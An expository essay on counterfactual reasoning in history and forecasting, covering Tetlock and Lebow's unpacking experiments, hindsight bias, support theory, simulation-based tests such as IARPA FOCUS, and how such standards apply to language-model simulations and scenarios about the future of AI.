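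A fairer use of "almost right" would count near misses on both sides. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) did this with their own results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They took forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about borders and nuclear weapons, which they could score in 2022, and asked how the scores would look if history had gone differently. The experts' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

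### Three lines of defence

There are three ways to resist an unwelcome close call, such as the claim that an American air strike on Cuba in 1962 would have led to nuclear war. Experts can deny the antecedent by saying that Kennedy was too cautious to have ordered the strike. They can deny the connecting principle by saying that Khrushchev would have accepted the loss. Or they can grant both and say that history would have returned to its course, because a first nuclear explosion would have frightened both leaders into a ceasefire and the Cold War would have gone on much as before.

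In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) measured which defences went with which beliefs. A *covering law* is a general law used to explain a particular event. Few political scientists think they have real laws, but many use their theories in the same way. Lebow's examples are nuclear deterrence and power transition, the theory that war becomes likely when a rising state catches up with a dominant one.

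The more strongly experts believed in such theories, the more they resisted close calls that contradicted them. Belief had an average correlation of 0.54 with rejecting the connecting principle or the lasting effects, but only 0.29 with rejecting the antecedent. Squaring these correlations shows that about 29 per cent of the variation in experts' answers about the later steps is associated with their theoretical beliefs, compared with 8 per cent for the antecedent.

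This difference makes sense because no theory of international relations covers a chauffeur's wrong turn, so someone who believes one can easily admit that Princip might have missed his chance. The same theory may cover in detail how governments respond to a provocation. The later steps are also safer to dispute, because there are no records of imagined events.

The correlations don't show whether experts are biased or consistent. Anyone with good reason to believe that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious should doubt that an air strike would have ended in nuclear war. The claim that history would have returned to its course is harder to justify. A theory of why nuclear wars don't start has no obvious implications for how one would end, so a deterrence theorist who predicts a quick ceasefire is relying on something else. A survey also can't show whether people's general theories came before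 their views of history. Some people may have adopted a theory because history already looked orderly to them.

Detailed evidence can sometimes settle whether a substitute would have appeared. In *Tetlock and Counter-factual History* (Bet On It), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that if Lenin had died in early 1917, his followers would not have overthrown Russia's provisional government under Kerensky. Another radical party could have tried, but in decades of studying the period Caplan has not heard of one that seriously considered it. He concludes that the Russian Civil War would probably not have happened, though he is less sure about the longer run, since other disasters might have ruined Russia later. Experts could give this kind of answer to any claim that history would have returned to its course, but they would need to know what all the possible substitutes were planning.

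### Why the past looks inevitable

People who know how something ended tend to think it was always likely to end that way, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He told some readers that the British had won, some that the Gurkhas had won, and some that the war had ended in stalemate, and he gave another group no outcome. He asked them how likely each result had been, given the facts in the account. Readers tended to give a higher probability to whichever result they had been told was true.

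Experts are also prone to hindsight bias. According to Collins, the forecasters in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* later misremembered their own predictions. Tetlock used Isaiah Berlin's terms to divide his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones. Foxes were better forecasters, and Collins notes that they were also less prone to hindsight bias.

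Lebow describes the same problem in his own field. Before 1977, a visit to Jerusalem by the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, seemed almost unthinkable. After Sadat went, scholars explained that shifts in the balance of power had made peace all but certain. Lebow thinks their method encourages this, because a researcher who works backwards from a known outcome finds the causes that led to it and has no reason to look for paths that could have led elsewhere.

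One remedy is to make people imagine other outcomes in detail. Lebow cites a 1977 experiment in which the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues gave people possible life histories of patients after therapy. People who read the histories judged the events in them more likely than people who didn't, even when the researchers told them the histories were entirely hypothetical. Lebow proposes using this weakness for vivid stories to counteract hindsight. Whether one bias can correct the other depends on how strong each is.

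### Why detailed stories look likely

People commit the conjunction fallacy because adding an event to a story can supply a reason for the rest, even though it makes the whole story less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a congress about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though both events together cannot be more probable than the suspension of relations alone.

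Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example is Linda, a 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. People often judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Other psychologists objected that the question was misleading. Ralph Hertwig argued that "bank tellers and feminists" might mean everyone who is either, as in "friends and relatives", so that people who gave it the larger number had made no mistake. He and Kahneman disagreed about what would happen with clearer wording, and ran experiments together in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The results varied between experiments.

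In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people, each of whom saw only one version of the question. On average, they estimated that 10 of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, but that 19 were bank tellers and feminists. The clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" produced almost the same average, 20, so Hertwig's explanation does not account for this result.

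The effect did not appear for James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. Participants estimated that 18 in 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15 were both Republicans and artists. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications, therefore records the result as mixed. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on context. A historian who reads a detailed counterfactual has good reason to distrust its appeal, but can't assume that detail always makes a story more convincing.

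Dividing an outcome into specific versions can have a similar effect. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why in *Support Theory* (1994). In their view, people don't judge the probability of an event directly. They judge a description of it, according to how much evidence comes to mind. If s(A) is the support for description A and s(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

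P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose an expert on the missile crisis finds support of 6 for a peaceful end and 4 for a violent one. The expert gives peace 60 per cent and violence 40 per cent, which correctly add up to 100. Someone then asks separately about fighting confined to Cuba, a wider conventional war and a nuclear war. Each question brings to mind reasons that the word "violent" did not, and the expert might answer 30, 20 and 20 per cent. Those answers give violence a total of 70 per cent, which adds up to 130 per cent with the 60 for peace.

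Dividing a general outcome in this way is called *unpacking*. Judgements are *subadditive* when people give the whole a lower probability than the sum of its parts. One possible explanation is that people take the mention of a specific version as a hint that it is likely. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had exactly that many children. A telephone digit gives no hint about how many children couples have, but the estimates for the different digits still summed to more than 100 per cent.

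Unpacking doesn't always make an outcome seem more likely, however. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that if a single question lists atypical examples of a category, people may judge the whole category *less* likely. So a historian who lists only far-fetched ways for the missile crisis to end in war could make war seem less plausible than if they had listed none.

### Unpacking the missile crisis

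Tetlock and Lebow tested unpacking on experts in three experiments. In the first, 76 experts judged how inevitable the outcome of the missile crisis had been. Lebow writes that one group only answered the questions. A second group first read about three junctures where the crisis might have taken a different turn, and a third read about the same junctures with three arguments for why each change was plausible.

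Experts who read the scenarios saw more contingency than those who did not. Lebow wrote in a 2000 article that the effect grew in proportion to the amount of detail. But in the full 2001 report, there was no difference between the groups given moderate and heavy detail. Reminding experts that the crisis had turning points seems to have been enough to produce the effect, and there is no good evidence that the nine additional arguments increased it.

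The first experiment has an obvious weakness because the researchers supplied the scenarios, and an expert might reasonably treat a list from two well-known scholars as evidence that the scenarios are plausible. In the second experiment, 64 experts did the unpacking themselves.

In this experiment, experts judged when some form of peaceful resolution had become inevitable and when all the more violent endings had become impossible, which are two ways of asking the same thing. They estimated how the probabilities of peace and of a more violent ending changed as the crisis went on. At any moment, the two should sum to 1. Some experts judged the violent endings as a single category. Others split them into more specific versions, for example by whether the fighting stayed local and whether anyone used nuclear weapons, and judged each one separately.

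In the third experiment, 63 experts answered questions about a much longer process, the West's rise to dominance over most of the world. The alternatives included worlds in which no civilization became dominant and worlds in which a non-Western one did.

| | Missile crisis | Rise of the West |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | 64 | 63 |
| Sum of probabilities, experts with low need for closure who unpacked | 1.38 | 1.41 |
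| Correlation between theory and judgement, without unpacking | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Correlation between theory and judgement, with unpacking | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Experts who did not unpack gave probabilities that summed to little more than 1, as support theory predicts for a choice between two undivided possibilities. Lebow, by contrast, had reported a year earlier that the two questions drew systematically different answers even when they appeared almost side by side. In the later experiments, the large discrepancy came from unpacking rather than from the wording alone.

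The experts with a low need for closure were the most affected. Such experts had been the least defensive in Tetlock's 1998 studies, but here they gave far too much probability to too many outcomes. A total of 1.38 might mean 75 per cent for peace and 63 per cent for the various kinds of violence. Experts with a high need for closure did not judge evenly either. They resisted the scenarios and so stayed closer to a coherent answer, though perhaps for the wrong reason.

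Unpacking also made the answers depend much less on theory. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes counterfactuals can change minds, but the samples were small. If about half the experts in each experiment unpacked, each correlation comes from roughly 32 people, and a drop of this size could occur by chance in perhaps one experiment in ten or fifteen. The result is more convincing because nearly the same drop occurred twice, with different questions.

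Only between 26 and 31 per cent of the experts whom Tetlock and Lebow approached took part. Those who did were probably more interested in counterfactuals than their colleagues, and may have been easier to persuade. The experiments therefore show how some experts reason, but not how large the effects are across the profession.

The experts also unpacked the alternatives to peace but not peace itself, which could have come in several ways too. Khrushchev could have withdrawn the missiles without conditions or traded them openly for American ones in Turkey, or the United Nations could have arranged a settlement. Support theory implies that peace would have seemed more likely if the experts had judged each of these separately. Some of the extra contingency must therefore come from the choice of which outcomes to unpack.

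### Imagining the future

Hindsight affects only judgments of events whose outcome is known, so experiments about the future can isolate the effect of unpacking. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock tested a method that consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Clients imagine a wider range of futures than usual and write a full story about how each could come about. Tetlock had his experts do this for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy.

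Caplan summarizes the results in *Mind Wide Open*, on Bet On It. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities summed to about 100 per cent. Afterwards every outcome seemed more likely to them, and for Canada the average total was 158 per cent. They also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so their forecasts became less accurate. Foxes who specialized in the country in question were affected most, because they knew enough to fill in the details of each story and were willing to take all the stories seriously. Hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the odder scenarios.

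Caplan takes this as a warning that people can easily become too open-minded. The evidence that the exercise made experts incoherent is good, because probabilities that add up to 158 per cent are wrong whatever happens to Canada. The evidence that it made them less accurate is weaker. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made experts take its break-up more seriously was bound to make their forecasts look worse. In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point, and if a few more of them had voted yes, the same exercise might have looked like a success. This is itself an "almost right" argument, although the vote count gives it some support.

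Dividing each probability by the total makes them sum to 100 per cent. If an expert's estimates sum to 158 per cent, an estimate of 40 per cent becomes about 25 per cent. The bias remains, because an outcome the expert has split into five versions will still have a larger share than one left whole.

Training may work better. In a later forecasting tournament, Tetlock and his colleagues taught some participants to build scenarios and others to reason about probabilities. The scenario training encouraged people to consider more futures, as the Canadian experts had been encouraged to do, but it added two warnings those experts had not received: not to predict too much change, and to remember that the probabilities of all the options must sum to 100 per cent. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that the training took less than an hour a year and was a rare case in which teaching people about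 their biases improved their judgement.

The best forecasters from that tournament, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, seem comfortable with the idea that things could have gone differently. In a class published by Edge (2015), a speaker described asking people whether important events in their lives were fated. Many feel that they were, but superforecasters readily accept that they could easily have married somebody else. This is only a correlation, and it concerns private life, but it suggests that people can take alternatives seriously without losing their sense of proportion.

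### Correction or overcorrection?

Tetlock and Lebow's results can be read in two ways. Unpacking may correct hindsight bias by reminding experts of uncertainty that they or their predecessors felt at the time and have since forgotten, or it may merely make them believe too many stories. Tetlock had already pointed out in 1998 that people can describe a willingness to entertain close calls as either open-mindedness or a lack of discipline.

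A total of 1.38 fits both readings, because it shows that at least one of the probabilities is too high but not which. Suppose the real chance of peace at some point in the crisis was 50 per cent. An expert who says 75 per cent for peace and 63 per cent for violence has overestimated both, the first perhaps because of hindsight and the second because of unpacking. But if the real chance of peace was 37 per cent, the estimate for violence was exactly right and all the error came from hindsight.

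The reduced influence of theory is just as ambiguous. If an expert's theory was wrong, relying on it less is an improvement, but if it was right, the scenarios distracted the expert from something true. In both experiments, experts judged how inevitable a known outcome had been, and nobody knows the correct answer for October 1962, let alone for the rise of the West.

The Canadian and Japanese exercises support the second reading for forecasts. Hindsight could not have biased the experts, because they didn't know the outcome, but unpacking still pushed their total probabilities far above 100 per cent. The same mechanism presumably operates when people think about the past, so some of the contingency that Tetlock and Lebow's experts found was probably an illusion. But the first reading could still hold for history, where unpacking can counteract hindsight bias. A historian who overestimates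 the chance of what happened may end up closer to the truth after imagining the alternatives, even if the method exaggerates their likelihood.

That is a reason to use unpacking on the past with some care, by dividing the actual outcome as finely as its alternatives and checking the total. It is a much weaker reason to use unpacking on scenarios about the future, because there is no hindsight bias for the exaggeration to offset.

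## Can judgements about what might have been be checked?

If we could score experts' answers, we could easily settle whether unpacking corrects them or misleads them. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts anyone can see how good the forecaster is. Historians who give a 70 per cent chance of war if Kennedy had bombed Cuba can't find out whether war would have followed, because he didn't bomb it. Levy quotes Goodman's statement that a counterfactual "can never be subjected to any direct empirical test".

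Researchers therefore check something close to the counterfactual instead. The best substitute is evidence about the real people whose behaviour the argument depends on.

### What archives can settle

Many politicians learned from the 1930s that appeasing dictators encourages them and that firmness restrains them. The failure of appeasement supports only the first half of that lesson. The second half assumes that Hitler would have held back if Britain and France had shown they were ready to fight. Lebow points out that researchers can investigate this using German documents, and historians have used them to look for the point after which nobody could have deterred him.

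The events of August 1939 offer some evidence of how Hitler responded to British firmness. He had ordered the attack on Poland for 26 August, but called it off the day before, when he learned that Britain had signed an alliance with Poland and that Mussolini would not fight beside him. He invaded on 1 September. British firmness may therefore have delayed the invasion, but by less than a week. It could have achieved more in 1938, when Germany was weaker, but historians need documents from that year to judge whether it would have.

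The Soviet evidence that Khrushchev overestimated Kennedy's resolve did more to weaken the claim that a firmer Kennedy would have kept the missiles out of Cuba. Kennedy had believed that Khrushchev doubted his resolve, and concluded that he had to force the missiles out or face a more serious challenge in Berlin. But archives are more useful for refuting a connecting principle than for proving an alternative history, and they can't show what Khrushchev would have done against a firmer president.

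Evidence is most useful for checking a judgement about what might have been when the chain of events is short and involves few people. After the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow, the agency asked a team of counterintelligence experts how it could have caught him sooner. They imagined various security procedures and asked which would have exposed him, given what they knew of his habits and his handlers' methods. Lebow says they could do this with some precision. It would be harder to work out how the Cold War would have gone if someone other than Gorbachev had become Soviet leader in 1985. Historians can study the careers and commitments of his rivals, but not how they would have responded to surprises.

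A historian who already knows the documents can also choose a principle to fit them. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy called retrodiction, which means predicting what unseen evidence about the past will contain. Britain's National Archives withholds many government files for twenty years, and historians often know which files are closed. They could publish their predictions, with a level of confidence for each, before the files open. The paper also proposes tournaments in which organizers describe the background to newly released documents and ask historians to predict their contents.

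They distinguish retrodiction from counterfactual reasoning because retrodiction concerns what really happened. But it can help test counterfactual claims. Someone who thinks Khrushchev would have fought after an air strike could predict that unopened Soviet files contain plans for retaliation, and an opponent could agree beforehand that finding no such plans would count against the claim. Neither would learn for certain what Khrushchev would have done, but at least one of them might have to give up an argument.

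### Extending the figures from peacetime

Some counterfactuals concern quantities that changed slowly before the event, so researchers can project the earlier figures forward. The historian Jay Winter studied how British losses in the First World War varied by age. According to Lebow, Winter used mortality data from Prudential life insurance policies. He used the figures from the decade before the war to calculate what each age group's death rates would have been from 1914 to 1918 in peacetime. Because the war began only in August 1914, he made a table of death rates for that year by combining the 1913 and 1915 tables in a ratio of roughly two to one. He then compared the actual death rates with his projections for each five-year age group and each year of the war.

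Some invented figures show why this works well. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 men aged 20 to 24 died in 1903, and that the rate fell steadily to 4 by 1913. Continuing the trend gives 3.7 for 1916. If 40 in every 1,000 actually died that year, the war killed about 36 of them. If the projection is wrong by a tenth, the estimate of war deaths changes by only about 1 per cent, because the war's effect is much larger than any likely error in the trend.

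The method is less reliable when the effect is smaller or something else happened at the same time. In the autumn of 1918, for example, an influenza pandemic killed many young adults. Whether those deaths count as losses from the war depends on whether the pandemic would have been as bad without troop movements, which historians can't determine from life tables.

Researchers can test a projection like Winter's on years without a war, such as by using figures up to 1908 to predict 1913's. Howerton (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, separates two reasons a projection may miss. Conditions may have differed from those it assumed, or the model may have been wrong even for the conditions it assumed. A peacetime test largely removes the first reason, so a miss would reveal a fault in the model.

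### Worlds that researchers can rerun

Diplomacy rarely produces such smooth trends, so some researchers build an artificial world and run it repeatedly. Lars-Erik Cederman did this in Tetlock and Belkin's 1996 volume to study *balancing*, states' tendency to arm or form alliances against any state that threatens to dominate them. Some theorists think balancing keeps the international system stable. Cederman's computer model was a grid of territories that each began as a small state. Some were predators, which attacked weaker neighbours and absorbed their land, and the rest only defended themselves. He could change one feature, such as the number of predators, and run the model again to see whether several powers survived or one conquered the others. Either could happen, so a stable balance did not follow automatically from states' pursuit of power.

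This does test a counterfactual, but only one about the grid. It can show that a theory's assumptions don't lead to its conclusion, though not how the states of Europe would have behaved without Napoleon.

The most ambitious attempt to score people's counterfactual judgements also used artificial worlds. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, planned to begin it in July 2018, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA*. Agencies learn from a failure by judging what would have worked better. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explained that hardly anyone had measured the accuracy of such judgements.

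IARPA chose the strategy game Civilization V, in which players build rival empires. Tetlock, whose team competed, explained in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that the game is complex, partly random and path-dependent, like real history, but lets the organizers find out what would have happened after a different move. Teams had to judge, for example, whether the Incas and the Swedes would go to war. Barbara Mellers, who worked with Tetlock, told the magazine Luckbox in *The Superforecasters* that they tested their counterfactual forecasts against simulated games.

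*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes a FOCUS-funded competition that used five other simulations, including the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi. Participants had one hour of training on a simulation and three on a method of analysis. They then worked in teams of three for 12 hours over six days. Each team answered 18 questions, six about each of three changes to a game. For each question, participants looked at how similar cases had turned out, listed at least five causes and divided their probability among several possible answers. They then discussed their disagreements and revised their forecasts.

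Widmer and colleagues compared ten ways of combining the team members' forecasts with a plain average. The best method included each person's first forecast as well as the revised one, which improved the error score by 0.0066. Giving more weight to people who had been more accurate about factual outcomes worsened the score by 0.0019. These differences are tiny, and with ten methods some would probably beat the average by luck, so the ranking might be different in a new competition.

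McDermott, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis*, built five versions of their method for five sets of FOCUS questions. They present this as flexibility, but it may also mean that a method suited to one artificial world needs rebuilding for the next.

IARPA says in *Intelligence Value* that FOCUS helped analysts correctly answer questions about how history would have differed if someone had acted differently, but it gives no figures. In the evaluation, hundreds of people predicted outcomes in simulations, not in real history.

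Researchers have since given similar tasks to AI models. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. The models read a report on a game at turn 60 and predicted its state 30 to 210 turns later. For counterfactual questions, the researchers copied the saved game, made one change, such as turning a civilization into a republic or giving it 500 gold, and let the copy run on.

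They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Information about the change improved the average score of each of the nine models in the main comparison, by between 0.013 and 0.062. A control test suggests that the models were responding to the change itself, because one model's score stayed almost the same when it was given conditional wording that described no real change.

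Across 30 models, the ranking in Freeciv correlated at 0.43 with the ranking on a benchmark of real events. But it correlated at 0.48 with a general index of AI capability, so stronger models may just do better at everything. The 0.43 also comes from ordinary forecasts, not forecasts about altered games. Lee and colleagues warn that skill against Freeciv's rule-based opponents may not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like opponents.

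Success in a simulation is reasonable evidence that a method helps people handle uncertainty, for instance by making them consider several outcomes. It is much weaker evidence that they know what Khrushchev would have done, because playing a game like Hanabi doesn't teach them his motives. Tetlock calls the step from simulated worlds to the actual one a "leap of faith". Researchers could test part of this step by training a random half of a group of analysts in simulations and checking whether they then did better than the rest at real conditional forecasts or at retrodiction.

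### Making rival schools state their odds

The silver standard that Scoblic and colleagues applied to American policy towards China relies on forecasts, and the future does eventually arrive.

They placed their four schools on a grid by how aggressive each thought China's intentions were and how strong it thought China's capabilities were. They summarized each school in an 800-word essay, cut that to 80 words, and translated the views into probabilities. By their estimate, the most alarmed school was 80 per cent confident that China had become more aggressive, and one of the calmer schools was 30 per cent confident.

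They then considered five possible futures and four changes to the past: Washington pressing Taiwan harder to build up its defences, taking a harder line in China's dispute with the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal, staying in the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, or not invading Afghanistan and Iraq. Four schools and five futures gave 20 forecasts, and repeating them for each change to the past gave 80 more.

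A *Bayesian net*, a diagram of beliefs linked by conditional probabilities, connects the steps. Suppose the alarmed school thinks China has a 45 per cent chance of lashing out militarily within ten years if it is aggressive, and 15 per cent if it isn't. These two figures are invented, but with 80 per cent confidence in Chinese aggression they give the school's actual forecast:

0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.39

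If a better-defended Taiwan reduced that confidence to 57 per cent, the forecast would fall to about 32 per cent. A large change in a belief about the present can therefore change a forecast much less. In the study, no change to the past made a likely future unlikely, and almost all the shifts were within the forecasts' margin of error.

The method makes vague disagreements checkable, because the forecast about China lashing out runs until 2031. If a calmer school gave that event only a 10 per cent chance, the alarmed school would be favoured by about four to one if it happened, and the calmer school by about three to two if it didn't. But this scores only the forecast, not the counterfactual, since a school could be right about 2031 and still be wrong about what a stronger Taiwan would have changed.

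The schools also haven't committed themselves to anything yet, because the researchers estimated all the numbers. Scoblic and colleagues recommend working more closely with each school's supporters. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) goes further and proposes that rival schools negotiate bets and stake their reputations on them. Experts who had agreed beforehand how far a result should change their minds would find it harder to say afterwards that they were almost right.

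### Language models as historical actors

Researchers have recently begun to use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to simulate the past. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) presents such simulation as a continuation of counterfactual history, since both are used to study what would have happened if some important factor had been different.

The Cuban missile crisis is a popular test. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), a model played out the crisis 60 times, with at most four moves per run, and 93 per cent of the runs ended in de-escalation. In *From Script to Stage* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), models designed a simulation of the crisis and then played the two governments. The simulation reproduced the peaceful ending, but it led to a limited conflict when Kennedy was a hardliner.

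The match with history is weak validation in both cases. Accounts of the crisis are common in the text used to train models, so the models may have been reproducing the known ending. Guo and colleagues also adjusted their instructions in response to the results, and their procedure introduces a "correction event" whenever the simulation departs from the storyline. These steps make a match with the historical ending unsurprising, and the hardline Kennedy scenario has no historical record to be checked against. The 93 per cent figure measures how consistently one model responds to one prompt, not the chance of peace in 1962.

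*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) notes that wargame studies have often found language models prone to escalate, with large differences between models. If a historian used one to predict how Khrushchev would have responded had Kennedy ordered an air strike, the answer might reflect the model's tendencies more than Khrushchev's.

Another approach is to grade a model's reasoning. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 what-if questions, 79 of them in the humanities and social sciences. A separate model, GPT-5.4, turned each answer into a diagram of causes and effects and checked whether the text supported each link. It also graded the answers on criteria such as keeping to the premise and dealing with uncertainty. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62 out of 100 overall. On the causal links alone, it scored 73 for science and technology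 but 57 for the humanities and social sciences. Like Lebow's tests of clarity and completeness, these grades can't show that an answer is true.

A fairer test would use a model whose training data didn't include the outcome. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that modern models were not convincing when asked to write as historical people. It also describes GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. Those books can't reveal how the First World War ended, but the model's prose is less fluent and cogent than that of writers from the period. *Chronologic* (2026) provides a way to measure progress by testing whether a model can answer accurately and in period style as, for example, an American fashion writer of the 1870s.

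Historians could ask a model trained only on text up to June 1914 to predict the following month, then score its answers against the historical record. They could not score its predictions for a July in which Franz Ferdinand was still alive, because no record of that July exists. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) acknowledges this limit in a proposal for two models that share the same past but receive different information about what came next. People could question both models, and researchers could see whether the conversations changed those people's views of what had been inevitable. The experiment would provide evidence about the people asking the questions, but researchers still could not check the invented history against a record.

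## Which of the standards apply to scenarios about the future of AI?

A *scenario*, a stepwise account of how the future might go, can eventually be checked against what happens. A scenario about 2028 can be tested this way once the year is over, but no record will ever show how an imagined July 1914 would have unfolded. However, a historian can compare the imagined July 1914 with the actual one, and there is no actual 2028 yet to compare a scenario with.

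Here is an invented scenario with four steps. During 2027 an AI laboratory automates half its research. Its models then improve twice as fast as before. A rival laboratory cuts its safety testing to catch up. In 2028 the government sends inspectors into both laboratories.

A counterfactual about Kennedy's air strike departs from the documented past once, and historians know what came before the departure and what really followed. The laboratory scenario is documented only at its starting point, the AI industry at the end of 2026, because none of its four steps has happened.

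Readers of counterfactuals are also in a different position from readers of scenarios, because only they are prone to hindsight bias. Lebow thinks people are deeply inclined to see the future as more open than the past. *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age* (Johnson, 2022) gives the example that people asked in 1913 about the chances of avoiding a world war would have answered very differently from people asked in 2022. Readers may therefore judge a counterfactual about 1914 too harshly and a scenario too leniently, especially if the scenario describes the future in vivid detail.

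A scenario about the future of AI can change the events it describes, which a counterfactual about the archduke's car in Sarajevo cannot. For example, officials who read the invented scenario might send in inspectors before the rival cuts its testing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists this effect among the limitations of AI forecasting.

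*How to Know the Future And How Not* (Hellmann, 2019) argues that knowledge of the past and of the future are largely the same type of practical know-how, and that neither is certain. That seems right for connecting principles, since "The rival would cut its testing" and "Khrushchev would have retaliated" both rely on general knowledge of how leaders behave under pressure. But historians can also look for Khrushchev's papers, whereas scenario writers may have no such records for the people who will run the rival laboratory in 2028, who may not work there yet.

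### Counterfactuals about the future

Steven Weber connected stories about the past with stories about the future in "Counterfactuals, Past and Future", his chapter in the 1996 volume. He valued counterfactuals mainly for changing how people think, and a story about the future can do that as well as one about the past. Johnson takes the term "future counterfactuals" from him. Lebow gives an example from late 1999, when New York City tested how its agencies would cope with widespread computer failures at the turn of the millennium. Officials were confident that the failures would not happen, but the exercise still gave them useful information about the agencies.

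Scenario planners call the assumptions that an organization normally plans around its "official future". Johnson thinks that evidence such as falling productivity and birth rates was enough to forecast the Soviet collapse fairly confidently, but that the official future, in which the Soviet Union lasted, was too firmly established. Hindsight may have influenced that judgement. Johnson uses Tetlock and Belkin's criteria to build three scenarios of nuclear escalation, one of which begins with an AI-enhanced cyberattack on military command networks.

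In "God Gave Physics the Easy Problems" (2000), Steven Bernstein, Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Weber argued that world politics is too open and changeable for the kind of prediction that physicists make. They compared it instead to evolutionary biology, in which researchers can explain how a species arose but cannot predict the next one. Fomin, Kokarev and colleagues, in *International studies in an unpredictable world*, describe the 2000 paper's proposal as supplementing general laws with concrete thinking about scenarios.

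Weber, Lebow and Stein had already tried this with 11 other scholars. In *Five scenarios of the Israel-Palestinian relationship in 2002*, Stein, Barnett and colleagues (1998) began with the forces driving the relationship and then asked four yes-or-no questions about 2002: would there be violence, would there be a negotiated agreement, would the Palestinians control more territory, and would they have an independent state? The answers can combine in 16 ways. The group thought all eight outcomes without violence unlikely and ruled out three of the others, which left five to develop into scenarios.

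At their first meeting, the scholars in Stein's group quickly and strongly favoured the official future, a two-state solution. Their confidence fell markedly when they worked out what it would require. Unpacking had the opposite effect on Tetlock's experts, who became more confident about each possible future of Canada after writing stories about it. This may be because Stein's group looked for conditions that all had to hold and for events that could disrupt them, while Tetlock's experts looked for ways each outcome could come about.

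Stein and colleagues published their scenarios four years in advance so that they could not later misremember them. In one, the Labor party returned to power under Ehud Barak, who had a comfortable majority in parliament and negotiated a two-state solution. Barak won the 1999 election, but his talks with the Palestinians at Camp David failed in July 2000. He had lost his majority by then, so a defender of the scenario could say that one of its conditions had not held. The grid of 16 outcomes had a clearer fault, because it included only outcomes in which the Palestinians kept the same territory or gained more. In 2002, Israeli troops reoccupied most of the main Palestinian cities in the West Bank.

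### The six criteria applied to a scenario

*Clarity* applies to AI scenarios, except for the advice to change one cause at a time. Each step of a scenario follows from the last and leads to the next, so the author has to specify them all. "Automates half its research" might mean that AI performs half the tasks or that it saves half the researchers' hours, and a laboratory could reach one long before the other. An author who leaves such terms vague can claim success whatever happens. Definitions can also shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, but their median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

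*Logical consistency* applies to AI scenarios unchanged. Suppose an author says that a laboratory's models improve twice as fast after AI takes over the research, because a shortage of researchers' time had been holding them back. Later, the author attributes the laboratory's lead to its larger stock of chips. If chips don't limit research, having more of them shouldn't give the laboratory a lead. The author could reply that chips become the limit once AI does the work, but then the models might not improve twice as fast.

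Goodman's problem of which facts to keep is partly easier for scenarios about the future. Supposing that a laboratory will automate half its research in 2027 contradicts no known fact about the past, so a scenario's author can keep all those facts. The author still has to decide which present conditions will last, which is the hard part.

*Historical consistency* applies only in part, because a scenario about the future has no actual history to stay close to. A 2027 in which the laboratory automates none of its research is no closer to the facts than one in which it automates half. The author must still describe the starting point correctly, including how much research AI already does. An author might try to measure departures from current trends rather than from history, but would have to defend the choice of trends.

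Max Weber's worry about predicting people in changed circumstances also applies, because the rival's response in the third step is less certain than it would be if the laboratory had changed little. But keeping departures small can defeat the purpose of a scenario. Johnson complains that defence planners rarely do more than extrapolate from present trends, and wants scenarios to be more imaginative.

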